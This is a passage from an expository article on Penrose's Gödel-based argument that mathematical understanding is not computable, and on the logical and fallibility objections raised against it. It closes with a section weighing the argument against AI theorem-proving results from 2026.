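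In December 2025, *A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* gave a similar answer to a related argument. Suppose I judge whether programs stop by running a procedure P, and I know that P is my procedure and is never wrong. The diagonal argument then lets me outdo P, which contradicts my being P. I can avoid the contradiction equally well by denying that I am P or by denying that I know P is never wrong. The note also shows that a machine applying the argument to itself has to check whether its own procedure is reliable, and that this check never finishes.

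### Inconsistent principles

Penrose had said he would like to hear from a professional logician about the new argument. Per Lindström argued in 2001 that it is inconclusive, and returned to it in 2006, when it was still not clear exactly why it fails. Stewart Shapiro analysed it in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument* (2003), with a reconstruction very similar to the one Stern later gave.

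In Stern's reconstruction, the argument needs just two principles about K:

- If A is in K, then A.
- If we have proved A, we may conclude that A is in K.

Every step of Penrose's argument is valid given these two principles. But John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that they are inconsistent in any theory with a little arithmetic, if they apply to all sentences. The proof again uses a diagonal sentence, this time a G equivalent to "G is not in K". If G were in K, it would be true, and so would not be in K. Hence G is not in K. This is equivalent to G, so we have proved G, and by the second principle G is in K, which is a contradiction. Since anything follows from inconsistent principles, both "I am F" and its denial follow from these.

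Stern credits Chalmers and Shapiro with already noticing that Penrose's principles conflict. An obvious remedy is a hierarchy, with one notion of provability for arithmetic, another for statements about the first notion, and so on. Stern, again following Shapiro, replies that the same difficulty recurs at each level and that Penrose's argument never reaches its conclusion.

Another approach is to treat truth as the source of all these paradoxes, adopt a consistent theory of truth, and require only that everything in K be true. This is the kind of solution Gödel was waiting for. Stern tried to rebuild Penrose's argument this way too. The argument then needs the principles that any statement implies its own truth, that truth carries over from premises to conclusion in a simple inference, and that an arithmetical statement is equivalent to the statement that it is true. These principles are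 also jointly inconsistent. Together with the principles about K, they remain inconsistent even when the rules for moving from a statement to its truth or provability apply only to sentences that do not contain the word "true". Stern calls the new argument "simply incoherent". That is a fair description of Penrose's 1996 version, which puts no limit on K. It is less clearly fair for the version with robots, whose trust is narrower, but that version has the problem of MJC's mistake.

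### Theories in which truth is safe

The stronger system in which Koellner studied the argument, DTK, extends a theory of truth due to Feferman. DTK distinguishes determinate sentences, which have a definite truth value, from indeterminate ones such as "This sentence is not true". From a proof of A we may conclude that A is true, or that A is in K, only if A is determinate. All arithmetical sentences are determinate, but "I am F" is not if it covers everything the language can express. Penrose's argument therefore fails in DTK at the same two steps as it does under Stern's restriction to arithmetic: the step to the soundness of F′ and the step that attributes the conditional to F.

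DTK does prove Gödel's disjunction, but for arithmetic it settles neither disjunct. Koellner shows that this remains true under stronger principles about K, and gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, gives a proof against mechanism that differs from Penrose's. It uses a theory of truth called KF, which Maudlin has defended. Let L be the sentence "L is not true", and suppose that the statements in K are exactly the theorems of some system that includes classical logic. The system then proves "L or not L", so this statement is in K. Everything in K is true, so "L or not L" is true. In KF a disjunction is true only if one of its halves is true, and here each half leads to a contradiction. So there is no such system.

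This argument seems to reveal nothing about mathematicians. It does not use Gödel's theorem, and it depends entirely on a quirk of KF, which proves both "L or not L" and that this sentence is not true. KF cannot even prove that the anti-mechanist conclusion is true. Stern thinks the argument relies on a pathological feature of the theory and does not find it convincing.

The most sympathetic formal treatment is Corradini and Galvan's *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022). They read "I am F" as the claim that F and the idealised mathematician agree about arithmetic. Because this claim is determinate, the two steps that Koellner rejected become legitimate. But they reach only the weaker conclusion that if some F matches us in arithmetic, we can know at least one truth that is not purely arithmetical and that F cannot derive. The sentences that DTK adds to those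 of arithmetic are about truth, determinateness and provability, so a mechanist who claims only that a machine could match human arithmetic can accept the result.

Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, conclude that every F differs from the mind in at least one of three ways: it fails to prove an arithmetical statement that humans can know, it fails to prove a non-arithmetical one, or it proves an arithmetical statement that humans cannot know. They accept that a machine might therefore surpass the mind in arithmetic, but add that humans could not then know that the machine is consistent.

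Their proof of this last point assumes that a consistent system proves only true statements of arithmetic, which is right for P-sentences but not in general. For example, PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves something that no human can know, because it is false. Yet anyone who knows that PA is consistent can know that this system is consistent too. The point does hold if the machine proves a P-sentence that is supposedly beyond human knowledge. Anyone who knew that the machine was consistent could see that it proved the sentence and conclude that the sentence was true, so the sentence would not be beyond human knowledge.

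## Whether mathematical reasoning could be unsound

Every version of Penrose's argument so far assumes that mathematicians reason soundly. Real mathematicians make mistakes, so a program that matched them would presumably make mistakes too. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and it doesn't stop a program that is sometimes wrong from asserting anything, including its own consistency. Penrose traces this objection to Turing. Of Penrose's nine critics, McDermott relied on it most.

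McDermott accepted conclusion G, that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm, but found it "a bit anticlimactic" because he thought nobody in their right mind would suppose that they use a sound one. He wrote that one mathematician's mistake is enough to confirm this, and gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 published a flawed proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Percy Heawood first exposed the flaw in 1890. McDermott argued that the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction for those eleven years, and he saw no reason to think any other period was free of contradiction.

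The example is weaker than it looks, because soundness requires only that the conclusions be true, and Kempe's was. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough, using an important ingredient from Kempe's attempt. The theorem is also a P-sentence, because it amounts to the claim that a search through all finite maps for one that needs a fifth colour never stops. Kempe therefore gave a bad proof of a true P-sentence.

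Gottlob Frege's mistake was more serious. He built a formal system as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. In Frege's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the system proved every P-sentence, true or false.

### The ideal standard

Penrose accepts that mathematicians often make mistakes, but says their errors are correctable. He thinks there is an impersonal standard of correctness, and that with enough time and perseverance mathematicians can normally tell whether an argument meets it. His claim is about what they can perceive in principle. He counts Kempe's and Frege's mistakes as correctable, and in *Shadows* he suggests that mathematicians have become more cautious since Frege's day about what they call unassailable.

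McDermott asked what, in practice, would mark a conclusion as unassailable. Publication in a reputable journal would not be enough, nor would a hundred years without a correction, because some errors have lasted longer. Provability in a formal system could not be the test either, since Penrose argues that no such system captures what mathematicians can establish. That seems to leave a subjective feeling, which Penrose needs to be both informal and guaranteed accurate. McDermott did not see how it could be both.

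Penrose replied that this conflict means our reasoning must go beyond computation. If we can guarantee that a set of rules is sound, we can also guarantee that it is consistent, which the rules do not prove. But this repeats conclusion G, and the argument depends on whether we can guarantee soundness. The reply shows that no fixed set of rules could capture such a guarantee, but not that people have one.

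Penrose also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding would come crashing to the ground". But when Frege's system turned out to be inconsistent, physics and engineering carried on, because the mathematics they used did not depend on his axioms. A mechanist can accept all the mathematics that science uses, since the objection requires only that mathematicians would accept and never correct one false P-sentence, perhaps in some remote part of set theory.

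Another of his replies covers only systems that people know about. He had argued that mathematicians who believe that F underlies their understanding must also believe that F is sound, and that this second belief leads to a contradiction. In *Shadows* he adds that unsoundness "does not help at all", because the belief leads to the contradiction even if F is unsound. Even if this is right, it limits only what people can consistently believe about themselves, and they could still be machines.

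McDermott rejected the step from "F underlies my reasoning" to "F is sound" because he thought it confused two things that people call formal systems. A deductive system has theorems, which are supposed to be true. A computer running a program is a formal system only in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next. He imagined a program that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". Everything it prints is a contradiction, but the rules for the computer's states are consistent because they never put it in two states at once. A slightly changed program could answer "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", and still contradict itself about everything else. Computers, like people, can be inconsistent about one matter and reliable about another, so a program can underlie someone's reasoning without being sound.

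The roboticist Hans Moravec defended inconsistency as useful in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a satirical sequel to the dialogue with the robot MJC. In it, the robot recalls a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry. Before trying to prove a statement, the program tested it by calculating lengths and angles in a diagram, and gave up on the statement if it failed. Rounding errors could make equal lines come out unequal, and the same diagram could give different results if the program constructed it differently. The tests still made the program much better at finding proofs. But the example also fits Penrose's position quite well, because the unreliable diagrams only determined what the program tried to prove, and the proofs themselves came from Euclid's postulates.

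### Filtering the robots' errors

In sections 3.17 to 3.21 of *Shadows*, Penrose tries to show that his argument against mechanism holds even if errors occur. If the robots sometimes star a false conclusion, the formal system that collects their starred P-sentences is unsound and the argument fails. Penrose therefore looks for a computational way to remove the false ones.

Penrose first supposes that any error in a starred assertion is due at least partly to chance, either in the robot's surroundings or in its internal workings. As McDermott describes it, all the simulated robots could then vote on each assertion. If errors are rare and independent, a majority will almost never make the same error.

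McDermott pointed out that the robots might not all work on the same problems. Some might devote themselves to category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, while others couldn't stand it, and it is unclear how anyone would get the others to vote on its theorems. The robots' errors may also not be independent, since robots that learned by the same methods could all miss the same mistake, much as Kempe's readers kept missing the same gap. Voting is a good way to remove slips, but it would not remove a false axiom that seemed obvious to every robot.

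Even a very reliable vote would not be enough, because soundness requires never accepting a false assertion, and there are infinitely many possible assertions. Penrose argues in section 3.20 that only finitely many of them matter. McDermott found this argument dense but "quite ingenious", and reconstructed it roughly as follows.

1. Let Q be a program that says whether computations stop, and that may change its answers. For questions up to length c, set a deadline T(c). Assume that Q is reliable, meaning that any answer it gives in the first half of this time and keeps until the deadline is correct. In McDermott's illustration, mathematicians have 500 years to answer a question of length 100, and another 500 to look for a mistake.
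2. Build a program Q* that runs Q on every question up to length c and collects the answers that survive, together with their logical consequences. When Q* receives the code of a program, it stops if it finds among these the statement that the program never stops when run on its own code.
3. Q* hardly gets longer as c increases, because c appears in it only as a number. So we can choose c large enough that "does Q* stop when run on its own code?" is itself a question of length c or less.
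4. If Q* did stop on its own code, it would have found the statement that it never stops, and this statement would be true. So it never stops, and Q does not settle on that answer by the deadline.

McDermott accepted the result that every reliable program misses something within a finite set of questions. But Penrose also needs mathematicians to be able to see the answer that Q misses, which requires them to know that Q is reliable. McDermott imagined a computerised Gauss on a CD-ROM, but that program would not be Q, because Q has to simulate many mathematicians and a large part of their environment. Anyone who proposed a candidate for Q would have to prove that no sequence of random inputs could ever lead it into a lasting mistake. McDermott conjectured that nobody could ever rule out that both the program and the human mathematical community were unreliable in this sense.

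Penrose complained that the computerised Gauss had little to do with his argument. He wanted his critics to explain the "conspiracy" that would apparently have to prevent any computational procedure from weeding out the errors in a finite set. But such a procedure always exists for a finite set. As McDermott noted, a program can contain a table of the right answers, though nobody can write the table without knowing them. Penrose needs a procedure that is short enough for step 3, and the robots or their makers must be able to know that it works. If they can't know this, there is no contradiction, and no conspiracy is needed to explain why they can't.

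### Programs that revise their answers

Putnam responded to Penrose's remark that mathematicians correct their errors on reflection. He wrote that simulating people who sometimes change their minds about what they have proved would require a program that can do the same. Such programs exist, but Gödel's theorem does not apply to them, because it applies to systems whose theorems, once proved, stay proved.

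A program can eventually be right about every P-sentence if it is allowed to revise its answers. Given a computation, it immediately answers "it never stops" and then runs the computation. If the computation stops, the program changes its answer to "it stops", so it revises each answer at most once. No sound formal system proves all the true P-sentences. However, nobody watching the program can tell, in general, whether an answer is final.

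These answers are not unassailable when the program first gives them, but mathematicians do something similar when they adopt new axioms and keep them until somebody derives a contradiction. Penrose allowed that it may "seem not unreasonable" for mathematicians to be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he asked his critics how mathematicians could then approximate such an ideal. The program helps answer this question because it is an ordinary program whose answers converge on a noncomputable ideal.

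The same program shows how errors can survive Penrose's safeguards. Suppose we accept the answers it still gives at a deadline that has a short description. Then "work out the deadline, count up to it, and stop" is also a short computation. This computation is still running at the deadline, so the program wrongly outputs that it never stops. No deadline with a short enough description can remove all the errors, even from a finite set of questions, and step 3 needs such a deadline. Mathematicians are far more careful than this program, and their errors may be easier to remove, but Penrose would have to prove this.

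Putnam also objected to the idealised mathematician. He wrote that it would be a great feat to discover the program that an actual mathematician's brain runs, but quite a different feat to discover the program that an idealised mathematician's brain would run. Finding the second program requires asking what ideal mathematics is like, which is a question about norms. Putnam thought that if no program captures our norms, this is hardly a problem for physics. The objection weakens Penrose's step from logic to the brain, because even if ideal mathematics were not computable, every actual mathematician could still be a computable and fallible approximation to the ideal.

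Chalmers warned against answering Penrose only by saying that mathematicians might reason unsoundly. If that were the argument's only problem, no sound formal system could duplicate certain parts of our arithmetical ability, and our capacity to see that Gödel sentences are true would depend on our being unsound. Chalmers found this implausible and thought it conceded too much to Penrose. A mechanist can instead suggest that mathematicians are sound but cannot know that the program behind their reasoning is sound.

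Fallibility matters more to the new argument, in which MJC goes mad because it will not stop believing that its starred assertions are infallible. McDermott thought it would be "much less traumatic" for the robot to admit that it must occasionally make mistakes, and that its claim to infallibility was one. Chalmers and McCullough's derivation gives even an error-free reasoner a reason to drop that claim. Penrose explained that he left most of his discussion of errors out of the dialogue because it was long and complicated, and because the necessary humility would not have suited MJC's arrogant character. In hindsight, he thought the omission was perhaps unfortunate.

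### Penrose's forecasts and the AI of 2026

Penrose also expected the machines' lack of understanding to show in practice. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage MJC's "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". He thought that sensitive enough questioning would in most cases expose a computer that had no genuine understanding. He argued mainly against stored answers, because a table with a reply for every possible conversation would have to be exponentially large. Such a table would be that large, but today's language models compute their replies rather than looking them up, and they converse fluently. In an interview in Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose also said it was "simply wrong" to think that neural networks trained for long enough will begin to develop qualities that look like human understanding.

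Mathematics has since become one of AI's strengths. *AI versus mathematics?* (Plus Maths) dates the change to about the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. In the autumn OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The committee that reviewed the proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard part is determining whether it proves the theorem announced. OpenAI's formal statement of the theorem was at first slightly too weak, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

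*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In 2018, Koellner had given PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an example of a system that nobody knew to be consistent. People now know that it is consistent because of a proof that a machine found.

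These results are strong evidence against Penrose's forecasts, but they don't affect his logical claim. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) follows Hilbert in defining a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Anything Lean accepts is therefore a theorem of a fixed formal system. If that system is consistent, no AI, however good, can find a proof within it that it is consistent.

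An AI can also argue informally, outside Lean, that Lean's rules are consistent, as a human would, but then no proof checker verifies the conclusion. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October and had human experts grade the answers. The best system solved nine, while every answer from another contained major errors. Programs like these are close to the algorithms McDermott described as "just as good, and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

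In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Aaronson similarly expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Penrose's question, however, is whether the machine understands the proof, not whether people do.

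Penrose still denies that AI is conscious. In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2026) writes that Penrose has repeatedly said AI lacks consciousness and should be called "artificial cleverness", because it mimics the output of intelligence without the insights behind it. Meyer replies that people who say this really mean "unlike me, it does not understand". In a 2024 conversation, posted by the Foundational Questions Institute as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, Penrose again explained why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics. Windows Central, in *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*, quotes him as saying that AI devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas".

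If a machine can mimic the output of understanding well enough, questioning it will not reveal that it lacks understanding, and Penrose's charge no longer depends on what the machine can do. The Gödel argument was more ambitious because it was meant to show a difference in output, namely a P-sentence that mathematicians can establish and the machine cannot. Deriving such a sentence for one of today's models from Gödel's theorem would require knowing that everything the model asserts is sound, and these models still make mistakes.
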